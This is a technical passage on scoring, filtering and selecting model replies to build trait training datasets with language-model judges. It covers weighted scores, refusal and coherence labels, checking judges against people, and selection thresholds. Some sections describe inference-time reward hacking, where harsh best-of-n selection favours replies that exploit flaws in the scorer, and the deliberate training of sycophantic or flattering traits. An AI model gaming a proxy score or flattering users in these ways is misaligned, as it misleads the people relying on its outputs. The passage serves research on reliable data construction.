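### Turning a judgement into a number

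The simplest way to get a score is to ask the judge for a number and take the one it writes. A judge is a language model, though, so it assigns a probability to every number it could have written. The probability-weighted score uses all of those numbers:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k k\,p(k)}{\sum_k p(k)}$$

Here $k$ runs over the numeric answers and $p(k)$ is the probability of each. Suppose the judge assigns probability 0.5 to 80, 0.3 to 70, 0.1 to 90 and the remaining 0.1 to words that are not numbers. The numerator is $40 + 21 + 9 = 70$, the denominator is 0.9, and the score is 77.8. Without dividing by 0.9, the score would be 70, almost eight points lower, because the judge might have begun with a word.

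With the same probabilities, if the researcher discarded non-numbers and sampled a single number, it would be 80 a little over half the time and otherwise 70 or 90. With a cutoff of 75, the reply would pass on two draws out of three, whereas it would pass every time under the weighted score. Always taking the most likely number would also give a repeatable answer, 80, but would ignore the probability on 70.

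Roe and colleagues computed their scores this way from the twenty most likely first tokens of the judge's answer. They say this gives more stable estimates than sampling one token, though they did not measure how much more stable. The method requires a judge whose provider reveals token probabilities. It also requires each number to be a single token, because some models write 75 as a 7 followed by a 5, which would make the first token misleading.

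Weighting removes the randomness of sampling, but it doesn't correct a judge that misapplies the rubric. It can also hide uncertainty. A judge that assigns probability 0.5 to a score of 0 and 0.5 to a score of 100 produces a weighted score of 50, and so does one that assigns probability 1 to 50. The even split suggests that the rubric allows two readings of the reply, so replies with a wide spread are good candidates for human review.

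A yes-or-no label is the easiest score to check against human judgments, because people only have to agree on one boundary. However, it doesn't record degree, so a researcher who later wants a stricter standard has to score everything again. A five-point scale does record degree, and a short description of each point makes its scores easier to interpret than the difference between 70 and 80 on a 100-point scale. But if 350 of 1,000 replies tie for the top mark and the dataset needs 200, the scores can't determine which 200 to choose.

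### A five-point scale for comparing models

Bhalla and colleagues used a five-point scale to test whether training had made a model more playful. They modified DPO to favour playfulness, using a weight $\lambda$ to control how strongly, and compared the resulting model with the same model trained with ordinary DPO. They wrote 100 prompts, such as "My favorite mug just broke", and sampled five replies to each prompt from each model.

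For each prompt, the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, received all ten replies side by side and rated the trained model's playfulness as none, subtle, clear, obvious or dramatic, which the researchers scored from 0 to 4. "None" meant that the trained model read like the baseline, and "dramatic" meant that playfulness dominated the reply and shaped its sentences as well as its vocabulary. The researchers told the judge to use the whole range and suggested counting the playful choices in each paragraph.

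In the same answer, the judge gave a separate yes-or-no label for coherence. Its instructions were to answer no only if the text was degenerate, badly off-topic or useless as an answer, and they specified that a dramatic reply could still be coherent.

Playfulness rose with $\lambda$, but at the highest weight, 32, a model could still rate highly for playfulness when its output was incoherent, because the style survived. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the trait score is misleading without the coherence label.

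A coherence check for loops and garbled text also cannot detect poor reasoning in fluent prose. At the same weight, average accuracy on 17 reasoning tasks was 10.7 percentage points below the baseline, and accuracy on one set of logic puzzles fell from 25.5% to almost zero. Detecting such losses requires testing reasoning directly.

The side-by-side design is better for comparing models than for selecting training examples. The judge gives one verdict on five replies, so the researcher can't tell which of them to keep. The score is also relative to the baseline, so a playful model scores 0 if the baseline is equally playful.

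Bhalla and colleagues did select individual replies when computing a steering direction for a trait. They sampled 2,400 replies, half prompted for the trait and half for its opposite, and a judge scored each from 0 to 100. They discarded refusals, then kept trait replies that scored at least 50 and opposite replies that scored at most 50. If fewer than five replies survived on either side, their program used the unfiltered set instead, which happened only for the trait "evil". That fallback is a poor choice for building a dataset because it turns the filter off when most of the replies are bad.

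### Missing scores

Sometimes the judge does not give a usable score, and *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) treats such scores as missing. The paper tests activation steering on 50 behaviours, from writing in capital letters to sycophancy and impersonating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 in three separate calls, for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Bas and Novak computed a probability-weighted score from the judge's twenty most likely tokens. They treated the score as missing if the total probability on numbers was below 0.25 or if there was a refusal.

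The limit of 0.25 guards against scores based on too little of the judge's probability. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.15 to 80, 0.05 to 60 and the other 0.8 to words such as "I" or "This", the formula still returns 75, but that score uses only 0.2 of the probability, which is below the limit. In the earlier example, the probabilities assigned to numbers added up to 0.9, well above it.

Leaving refusals out of the mean trait score is riskier. Suppose the model refuses 40 of 100 requests and the other 60 replies average 80 for the trait. The mean is 80 if refusals are left out and 48 if they count as zero. The first figure measures how strong the trait is when the model answers, and the second measures how much of it a user would see on average across all requests. Either can be useful if the researcher also reports the number of refusals. When the scores are used to build a dataset,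 the filter should reject any reply that has no score.

Bas and Novak do not specify whether "refusals" means that the model declined the user's request or that the judge declined to give a score. The difference matters for harmful traits because a judge may be most likely to decline when a reply is extreme, so dropping unscored replies would remove some of the strongest examples. It is safer to record these replies separately and rescore them with another judge or by hand.

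### Refusals in character

Refusal and trait vary independently. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with answers from Open Character Training models to the question "Where can I buy steroids?" The original Llama model replied, "I can't help with that." The sarcastic version joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. A caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, a casual one said it wasn't comfortable helping with that kind of thing, and a poetic one described how rivers carve stone with patience. Lambert counts every reply as a refusal, as do Maiya and colleagues, who trained the models.

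A trait judge should give a sarcastic refusal a high score for sarcasm, and a refusal judge should still mark it as a refusal. Whether it belongs in the dataset depends on the developer's aim. A developer who wants a sarcastic assistant that still declines dangerous requests may want to keep some sarcastic refusals of those requests, but would want to remove a refusal to give a pasta recipe.

These examples also show why searching for stock phrases works badly. The poetic reply contains no "I can't" or "I'm sorry". Conversely, "I can't recommend this, but here are the steps" contains a stock phrase and then complies.

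Some of the replies are harder to classify than they appear in Lambert's summary. The sarcastic model mentioned legal supplements, and another, trained to protect people, offered information about legal alternatives. Neither reply included a place to buy steroids, so both are refusals under a yes-or-no label, but they are partial refusals under the three-way rubric above because they offer a substitute. Counting them as refusals is enough to measure whether the model gave out dangerous information, but the partial label is more informative for measuring how often users leave with nothing.

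Disclaimers create the opposite problem, because a reply can sound reluctant and still comply. In an example from Bhalla and colleagues, a Llama model refused an unsafe request and redirected the user. After preference training on a public dataset, it followed the request more closely and added disclaimers. A judge that reacts to cautious language could mark both replies as refusals and miss the change.

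### Refusal rates

A refusal label records whether a single reply is a refusal. If $r$ of a prompt's $n$ rollouts are refusals, its refusal rate is $r/n$. If the model refuses one prompt in none of 20 rollouts and another in 18 of 20, the overall rate is 45%, but the prompts' own rates are 0% and 90%. The labels let the researcher discard the 18 refusals. The 90% rate is a reason to rewrite or drop the second prompt, since its two non-refusals may be unusual in other ways.

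Rates estimated from a few samples are very uncertain. If a prompt's true refusal rate is 45%, five rollouts will contain no refusals about one time in twenty, so five answers in a row don't show that the model rarely refuses the prompt. Twenty rollouts give a much better estimate, and the researcher can save money by running that many only for prompts that seem doubtful.

It also helps to calculate separate refusal rates for different kinds of request. Bhalla and colleagues tested harmful requests, harmless ones, and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Preference training made their models refuse less in all three groups. This is a loss of safety for harmful requests but an improvement for both kinds of harmless request, and a single overall rate would have combined the two effects.

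### Measuring coherence

Bas and Novak's results show how far a trait score can diverge from text quality. On personality traits, steered replies scored slightly higher for the trait than replies from the same model with a prompt, averaging 90.8 against 87.9. But across all 50 behaviours, mean coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Mean relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

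Scoring relevance and coherence separately helps identify which one an output lacks. "Your years in Australia have given you such insight!" is fluent but ignores the question about parliament. A rubric that combined the two would give it a middling score, but a half-garbled answer could also get one.

The relevance rubric in that study also penalised hallucinations, meaning invented facts. That is reasonable for most purposes, but in a dataset of narrow sycophancy every good example repeats a falsehood, so the judge would mark down the replies the researcher wants. The same problem arises for a trait such as giving bad advice. For these traits, the coherence and relevance rubrics should explicitly allow false content.

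Some checks don't need a judge. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, on average, per token. Garbled text usually has high perplexity, but a long loop has low perplexity, because after the tenth "so right" the eleventh is easy to predict. Roe and colleagues got around this by calculating perplexity over short blocks, without the text that came before. For a block of $m$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_m$,

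$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{block}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)^{-1/m}$$

where each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it in the same block. Earlier repetitions lie outside the block, so they can't make the text look normal.

They also measured the share of characters that were emojis and the average length of sentences. A model they trained to be superstitiously optimistic reached roughly the maximum trait score with replies that mostly repeated lucky emojis, which a simple count would catch. In some DPO runs, sentences became drastically shorter while the judge's coherence score fell only a little. Such counts work best as warnings. A person should look at the outliers before setting a limit, because a poem has short lines and a playful reply may have several emojis.

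Another approach is to ask a judge which of two replies is more coherent. Maiya and colleagues did this to compare their trained models with steered ones, and the judge preferred the trained models in 78% to 94% of comparisons. Judges can favour whichever reply comes first, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same. Dropping the other verdicts can exaggerate a difference. If the verdict flips on 300 of 500 pairs and the other 200 split 150 to 50, the win rate is 75%, although the judge preferred the winning side in both orders for only 30% of all pairs. Pairwise verdicts also can't show whether either reply is good enough to train on.

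### Checking the judge against people

The direct way to validate a judge is to have people label a sample of replies with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's scores or knowing how the researcher produced each reply. At least two people should label each reply. If they often disagree, the rubric is unclear and no judge can match them all.

Suppose people label 300 replies and settle their disagreements, and the researcher compares the result with the judge's decisions.

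| | People: trait present | People: trait absent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 48 | 18 |
| Judge: fail | 12 | 222 |

The judge agrees with people on 270 replies, or 90%. That sounds good, but a judge that failed every reply would have scored 80%, because the trait is absent from most of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the judge and the people kept their own pass rates but chose independently. The judge passes 22% of replies and the people pass 20%, so $p_e = 0.22 \times 0.20 + 0.78 \times 0.80 = 0.668$, and $\kappa$ is about 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

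For a dataset, precision matters more than either figure. People agreed with the judge on 48 of the 66 replies it passed, or 73%, so more than a quarter of the training examples would lack the trait despite 90% agreement. The 73% estimate has a margin of about 11 points either way, so it is worth labelling more of the replies the judge passed. The researcher should then correct the rubric and test it on new replies, since a rubric adjusted to fit the first 300 will do well on them. Refusal labels and coherence scores need the same checks, and a judge that works for one trait may fail on another.

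Even a quick reading of samples can reveal a judge's mistakes. When Bhalla and colleagues searched for creative writing, their judge marked 7,997 pairs as creative and sorted them into types. The researchers read samples and found more mistakes in the miscellaneous type, which included speeches in character, so they dropped all 1,637 pairs of that type.

Published trait studies often check their trait scores less thoroughly than this. Roe and colleagues relied on earlier findings that language-model judges in general are about as accurate as human evaluators and that GPT-4o-mini does reasonably well compared with GPT-4o. Those findings don't show how well GPT-4o-mini recognises superstitious optimism. Bhalla and colleagues used a single judge and say that checking it against others would strengthen their results. Maiya and colleagues say the same of their own work and also recommend human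 raters. Bas and Novak report no human check. The scores in these studies are therefore better evidence of large differences than of small ones. Roe and colleagues, who tested each model with 12 questions per trait, counted a trait as amplified only if its score rose by at least 15 points, to stay above the noise in their scoring.

### Common errors

Length can raise a trait score because a long reply has more room for flattery or jokes. Counting these per paragraph, as Bhalla and colleagues suggested to their judge, reduces the effect. To test for it, a researcher can take replies that people rated equally strong and check whether the judge scores the longer ones higher. The researcher can also pad a reply with neutral sentences and score it again.

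Style causes a similar error. Bas and Novak warn that their judge may have favoured easily detected caricatures over subtle, realistic expressions of a trait. For sycophancy, a judge might give 95 to a reply full of exclamation marks and 60 to one that calmly plans a visit to parliament in Sydney. Keeping only the highest-scoring replies would then produce a student that gushes, and would also favour replies that scored too high by chance. If the calm version is the target, the rubric needs calm examples at the top of its scale.

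A strong trait can also lower the coherence score even when the text is clear. A judge may mark down heavy sarcasm because it is unlike an ordinary assistant's reply. Bas and Novak scored each quality in a separate call, which keeps the judge from basing one score on another but doesn't remove this penalty for style. Their low coherence scores for steered replies could therefore reflect style as well as real breakdown. A researcher can estimate the penalty by writing a dozen replies that are clear but extreme in the trait, and mixing them in with the candidates. If the judge gives them low coherence scores, the filter will remove good examples of the trait along with the garbled ones.

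## Choosing thresholds and assembling the dataset

After the judge scores the rollouts, the researcher chooses which ones to train on, and this choice can change the dataset considerably. A cutoff of 50 keeps mild examples of the trait that a cutoff of 90 removes. Taking the highest-scoring reply to each prompt gives a different mix of prompts than either cutoff.

### What a filter does to the teacher's outputs

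Let $p(y \mid x, e)$ be the probability that the teacher writes reply $y$ to message $x$ under the elicitation prompt $e$, and let $A$ be the set of replies that pass every filter. The kept replies then follow the distribution

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, e)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in A]}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x, e)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in A]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y \in A]$ is 1 if a reply passes and 0 if it fails, and $Z(x)$ is the acceptance rate for message $x$. If $Z(x)$ is 0.2, every acceptable reply is five times as common among the kept replies as among the raw rollouts. The acceptable replies keep their frequencies relative to one another, and the filter can't add a kind of reply that the teacher never writes. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives the same formula for screening out toxic text with a threshold.

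Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that of all distributions containing only acceptable replies, the filtered one is closest to the model it came from. The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of $q/p$ over the kept replies. That ratio is $1/Z(x)$ for every one of them, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, e)\big) = -\ln Z(x)$$

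An acceptance rate of 50% gives a divergence of 0.69, 20% gives 1.61 and 2% gives 3.91. The divergence measures how selective the filter is, not what it selects for. A filter that kept only replies with an even number of letters would accept about half of them and have a divergence of about 0.69, the same as a trait filter that accepted half. Keeping a random half gives a divergence of zero, because a reply's content then doesn't affect whether it is kept.

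This divergence starts from the prompted teacher, but the student has no elicitation prompt. When the teacher and student are the same model, the student's distance from the data is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big) = -\ln Z(x) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\ln \frac{p(y \mid x, e)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The added term measures how much more likely the instruction made the kept replies. Suppose 20% of a model's replies pass the sycophancy filters when it is instructed to defer, and 1% pass without the instruction. The KL divergence of the kept replies from the prompted model is $-\ln 0.20 = 1.61$ nats, but their divergence from the unprompted model is at least $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$ nats. The student may therefore still have a lot to learn when the acceptance rate is high.

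Prompting and then filtering also gives different data from filtering the unprompted model. Write $g$ for the unprompted model's acceptable replies. Kim and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, e)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,q) - \ln Z(x)$$

The left side is the prompted model's mismatch with $g$. Filtering removes the part equal to $-\ln Z(x)$ and leaves $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,q)$. For example, a model might defer to users in many ways when unprompted, but open every reply with "You'd know better than anyone!" when instructed to defer. All of those replies pass the filter, so filtering can't restore the variety. Kim and colleagues found that prompting captured less of the variety in $g$ than a model they trained to approximate $g$. Still, an unprompted model with a 1% acceptance rate needs about 100 samples for each accepted example, compared with five for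 the prompted model, so most researchers will accept the narrower data.

### How many rollouts to generate

Suppose 80% of rollouts are not refusals, 30% of those reach the trait cutoff, and 85% of those are coherent. The acceptance rate is

$$0.80 \times 0.30 \times 0.85 = 0.204$$

and 1,000 examples need about $1{,}000 / 0.204 \approx 4{,}900$ rollouts. Each percentage applies to the replies that survived the filter before it. Multiplying three rates measured on all the rollouts would be right only if the qualities were independent, and they often aren't. If the strongest examples of the trait are also the most garbled, the true yield will be lower.

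A run of exactly 4,900 rollouts would produce fewer than 1,000 passing ones about half the time. Around 5,200 gives a comfortable margin if rollouts are independent, but rollouts of the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, so a larger margin is sensible.

The order of the filters affects how many judge calls are needed, but not which replies survive. If refusals are removed first, the judge makes 4,900 refusal checks, 3,920 trait checks and 1,180 coherence checks, or 10,000 in total. Scoring every reply on all three would take 14,700. The extra calls can be worth making because they let the researcher change a cutoff later without running the judge again.

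Reports should state the order of the filters as well as their cutoffs. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) does this, although its filters select replies for evaluation rather than training. The researchers first removed off-task output such as code, then replies with a coherence score of 50 or below, and then replies with no numeric alignment score, which included refusals. Reports on training pipelines often give less detail. Lambert notes that the literature poorly documents which prompts to use and how to sequence this kind of selection.

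### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

An overall acceptance rate can hide large differences between prompts. If three prompts have acceptance rates of 2%, 20% and 60%, and ten replies are sampled for each, they supply on average 0.2, 2 and 6 accepted replies, or 2.4%, 24.4% and 73.2% of the data. For sycophancy, the 60% prompt might contain a harmless mistake about a film's release date and the 2% prompt a mistake about a drug dose. The student would be trained mostly on examples of deference about trivial matters, and a researcher who wanted it to defer on serious matters too might not notice the imbalance until testing it.

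The gap in coverage is just as serious. With ten samples per prompt, 82% of prompts with a 2% acceptance rate get no accepted reply and drop out of the dataset.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in mathematics, where a reply passes if its final answer is correct. It examined a popular dataset whose builders had sampled every problem equally often. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original collection, but the dataset had no new correct solutions for 51.1% of them, and solutions at that level made up only 10.5% of the samples.

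They tried two remedies. The first was to sample until every problem had 40 correct solutions. The second was to aim for a number of solutions proportional to the problem's failure rate, up to 192, with at least one for each easy problem. Both limited the raw samples per problem so that sampling would stop even if the model never solved it. The resulting datasets had about 590,000 examples each, and models trained on them scored higher on average across six benchmarks than models trained on the same number of examples from equal sampling.

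Capping the number of accepted replies per prompt reduces the imbalance between prompts. With ten samples and a cap of two, the three prompts above would supply about 5%, 41% and 54% of the data. The cap stops the easy prompt from dominating, but only more sampling can yield more accepted replies for the hard one. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes sampling in rounds to save compute, with two samples for every problem, ten for those still unsolved and 100 for those that remain. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) includes repeating scarce examples until each prompt appears equally often. Repetition requires no extra generation, but it adds no new wording, and a student model can memorise a reply that appears ten times.

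The limit on attempts also affects which prompts are lost. In its rejection-sampling experiments, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) dropped a prompt if none of five replies passed. Under that rule, a prompt whose replies pass 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of being dropped. The paper reported the number of dropped prompts, and anyone using such a limit should do the same.

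Sampling can favour hard prompts too strongly. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), on adaptive sampling for reinforcement learning, compares two ways of favouring prompts with a low success rate $p$. Sampling in proportion to $1/p$ left easy prompts with too few samples, and the researchers recommend a more moderate weighting, such as $1/\sqrt{p}$. For the prompts above, $1/p$ gives the hardest one 30 times as many samples as the easiest, and $1/\sqrt{p}$ gives it about 5.5 times as many.

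A rare pass on a hard trait prompt may be the judge's mistake, whereas a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem is usually a good example. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 1% of replies that lack the trait. If 1% of the replies to a prompt truly have the trait, about half of the accepted replies are errors, but if 60% have it, fewer than 1% are. Sampling a hard prompt 500 times therefore collects errors along with rare good examples, so a person should read the accepted replies.

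### Selected replies are weaker than their scores

Selection also makes the judge's ordinary errors matter more. A reply can score 85 because it shows the trait strongly, or because the judge happened to overrate it, and a high cutoff favours both. Suppose the true strengths of a set of replies have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and the judge adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. If both are normally distributed, the expected true strength of a reply that scored 85 is

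$$50 + \frac{15^2}{15^2 + 10^2}\,(85 - 50) = 50 + 0.692 \times 35 = 74.2$$

Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects the whole dataset. With a cutoff of 75, the kept replies would average about 83 in score but about 73 in true strength, which is below the cutoff.

Averaging four independent judgements cuts the error variance from 100 to 25. The fraction becomes $225/250 = 0.9$, and a reply with an average score of 85 has an expected true strength of 81.5. Four calls to one judge are not fully independent, because they repeat any consistent bias, such as one towards replies with exclamation marks. If such biases account for 64 of the 100 units of error variance, four calls only reduce the total to 73, and the expected strength is 76.4. Using the probability-weighted score doesn't remove these biases either. Using different judges or differently worded rubrics should help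 more.

Hu and Tang (2026) measured how large the effect can be in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Their models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The models were choosing among instructions rather than replies, and the noise came from the choice of questions, but a judge's error inflates the scores of selected replies for the same reason.

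They also found that scoring the initial and current instructions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The equivalent for a trait dataset is to rescore a random sample of the accepted replies with a judge that was not used to select them, and to report that average. The average of the scores used to accept the replies will nearly always be too high.

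### When harsher selection makes the data worse

If regression to the mean is the only effect, a higher score still implies a better reply on average, so stricter selection helps, though less than it appears to. This no longer holds if the highest scores go to replies that exploit a flaw in the scorer.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* using best-of-$n$ selection, which, like RAFT, keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ replies. They distinguish the proxy reward, used to select replies, from the true reward, which measures what the researcher wants. In a controlled test, they generated 60,000 replies to one prompt and made the two rewards identical except among the top-scoring replies, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true one. As $n$ grew, the true reward of the selected reply rose and then fell, while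 its proxy reward kept rising.

Suppose the rewards disagree only on the top 5% of replies. The best of $n$ replies comes from that group with probability $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40% for $n = 10$ and 92% for $n = 50$. A flaw confined to 5% of replies is therefore minor under mild selection but affects nearly every selected reply under harsh selection.

The researchers built that flaw into the scorer, so they also tested proxies whose flaws arose more naturally. They trained small reward models, of 44 million parameters, on the preferences of a better reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then selected from 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. With some of these proxies, true reward again rose and then fell as selection became stricter. With others, selection only lowered true reward,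 so it was best not to select at all.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once, which makes the turning point easy to look for. A researcher with a sycophancy dataset could ask people to rate 50 replies from each ten-point score band between 50 and 100. If the ratings stop rising once scores pass 80, a cutoff of 95 requires a lot of rollouts and may give a worse dataset than a cutoff of 75.

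### Thresholds, the best few, and weights

A fixed threshold keeps every reply above a set score. It applies the same standard to every prompt and can be stated as one number, but the size of the dataset varies and easy prompts supply most of it. Keeping the top $k$ replies per prompt fixes the size and the balance across prompts, but it accepts poor replies on hard prompts when there are no better ones, and discards good replies on easy prompts. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers use "rejection sampling" to mean the best-of-$n$ rule, so a reader often has to check which rule a dataset's builders used.

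The two rules also require different kinds of accuracy from the judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts for quality and compared its scores with reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 across all replies, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Choosing the reply the judge scored highest gave 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over a random choice. The judge picked the best of the four replies 31.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

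Much of the trouble came from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, and 67% of pairs of replies to the same prompt tied. When Landesberg showed the judge two replies and asked which was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on a matched set of pairs, and the judge achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement, up from 21.1%. The set included some easy pairs with a deliberately bad reply, which makes both results look better, and the gains were less consistent when the judge chose among four replies. Pairwise judging is still worth trying for keeping one reply per prompt.

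In the study, about 74% of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts, and only 26% was between replies to the same prompt. A single fixed cutoff on scores like these would mostly select certain prompts rather than the better-scoring replies to each prompt. Trait scores under an elicitation prompt may divide differently, but the split is easy to calculate from a pilot run.

Combining a minimum score with a cap on the number of replies kept from each prompt works well for most trait datasets. The researcher then picks among the qualifying replies at random rather than by highest score, which avoids selecting a second time for the judge's errors. Prompts with no qualifying replies drop out of the dataset instead of contributing bad ones.

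Weighting keeps more of the replies and lets better ones count for more. With scores $s_i$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a common choice is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}, \qquad L = -\sum_i w_i \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, all replies count equally, and when it is very large, only the top one counts. For scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and $\lambda = 5$, the weights are 72%, 26% and 2%. Khalaf and colleagues used the same weights as the probabilities of picking each reply. In their test with disagreement on the top 5%, when $n$ was around 50 or more, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than always picking the highest-scoring reply. Finding that $\lambda$ required some true rewards, which for a trait would mean human ratings.

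A researcher might also want the student to learn from the rejects by giving them negative weights, but doing this directly breaks training. With a negative $w$, the loss $-w \ln p$ has no lower limit, so the student can keep reducing it forever by making the rejected reply less likely. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the loss to prevent this and reported better results on mathematics than training on accepted samples alone. Its rewards were based on whether an answer was right. A trait score is a less reliable guide to which replies a model should unlearn. When the trait is sycophancy, for example, the rejects include accurate, polite corrections.

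### What strict filters remove

Each filter has a cost when it is too strict as well as when it is too loose.

| Filter | Too loose, it keeps | Too strict, it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Corrections with a flattering opening | Calm or subtle deference, leaving mostly gushing replies |
| Refusal | Deferential replies that decline the task | Partial help and sensible warnings, along with most replies on risky subjects |
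| Coherence | Loops, stray text in another script, answers to a different question | Clear replies in an unusual style, such as heavy sarcasm or verse |

If a strict filter removes every refusal from the training data, the student may refuse less often in general, including when it should. The filter also removes whole subjects, because the prompts that draw refusals are mostly about topics such as medicine, weapons and crime. To train the trait without making the student less cautious, a researcher can keep a separate set of dangerous requests with ordinary refusals and exempt it from the filter.

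Coherence cutoffs can vary widely even within one project. *Conditional misalignment* uses a cutoff of 50 in most of its tests and 99 in a variant where the researchers wanted only clearly coherent answers. A cutoff of 99 is cautious for measurement, but it would probably discard many good replies if used to select training data. A yes-or-no check for severe failures, like the one Bhalla and colleagues used, is less likely to discard them.

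The ordinary replies in a triggered dataset need a low trait score, so the filter should keep those that score below a cutoff. Applying a single minimum score to the whole dataset would delete them.

### Duplicates and repeated patterns

The replies that pass the threshold are often alike. Judges tend to give near-copies similar scores, so a dataset of 1,000 accepted replies may contain far fewer distinct examples. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies matter more. Researchers usually look for them with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with very similar embeddings probably make the same point in similar words, so the researcher keeps only one. The same check works for prompts.

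Comparing texts in pairs won't reveal a habit that many otherwise different replies share, and selection can make such a habit more common. Suppose 30% of rollouts open with a compliment, and the judge passes 40% of those but only 20% of the rest. Compliments then open 46% of the accepted replies, and the student learns the compliments as well as the deference.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into this problem while training positive traits into Gemini 3 Flash. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote and then refined replies with the relevant trait in its system prompt. The team filtered out unrealistic or poor replies, removed prompts with similar embeddings, and trained Flash on the rest without the system prompt. One target trait was "appropriate agency", which the team illustrated with replies that asked for clarification when a user's question was underspecified. The trained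 model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

Every example in that dataset was reasonable, so scoring replies one at a time could not reveal the problem, which was that the dataset had too few clear questions with direct answers. Any trait that should appear only under certain conditions needs ordinary examples like these, where those conditions are absent. The team describe the general problem as training on too much data of the form "if X then Y", which teaches a model to always do Y.

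*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in training sets assembled from many separate datasets. If a layout or phrasing is common in one part of the data, a model can learn to associate it with the behaviour in that part. In one example, a model rejects true facts when a question has a particular format.

The Google DeepMind team built a three-step check for patterns of this kind. First, a language model scans the examples in batches and lists recurring structures, phrases and behaviours. The second step merges the lists and drops anything found in only one scan. The last step turns each remaining pattern into a yes-or-no judge and counts how often the pattern occurs in a larger sample. The check can run before training, when the data is still easy to fix.

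They then tested the effect of removing two patterns that each appeared in more than 20% of the data: opening with emotional validation, and opening with a direct agreement or disagreement with the user's premise. Retraining without the examples that contained a pattern reduced it only from 26% to 20% of replies for validation and from 52% to 41% for the direct opening. Much of each habit probably came from the rest of the training data or from the model's earlier training. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, likewise found that removing the examples that seemed responsible for a habit, such as bold formatting, often changed it little.

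The team had suspected that emotional validation led the model to confirm users' delusions, but removing it left the delusion score about the same. A pattern can be common in the data and visible in the model without causing the behaviour that worries researchers, so they need to retrain the model to find out whether the pattern is the cause.

### Testing a filter against a random subset

If a student improves after training on filtered data, the filter may not be the cause. The filtered set is also smaller than the full one, its replies may be longer or shorter, and the student may have seen each example more times. The control is to train on a random subset of the same rollouts, matched to the filtered set in number of examples, number of tokens and training schedule. The clearest published examples come from work on training agents, which are models that use tools over many steps.

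In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to assess software fixes without running them. They ranked about 16,000 rollouts by the judge's score and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on the top 4,000. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on a random 4,000 and, separately, on all 16,000. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on three versions of SWE-bench, a test made from real software issues.

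| Training data | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| All 16,000 | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| Random 4,000 | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| Top 4,000 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |

On the Multilingual test, the top 4,000 beat the full set by 6.4 points, but the random 4,000 beat it by 3.0. Using less data, even chosen at random, therefore gave almost half of the apparent benefit of filtering, and the judge's selection gave the other 3.4 points. On the Verified test, the 2.4-point gap between the top and random sets amounts to 12 of 500 problems and could be chance. The agreement across all three tests is more convincing than any single result. The random set had the same number of rollouts as the top set, but matching the number of tokens as well would have been a stricter control.

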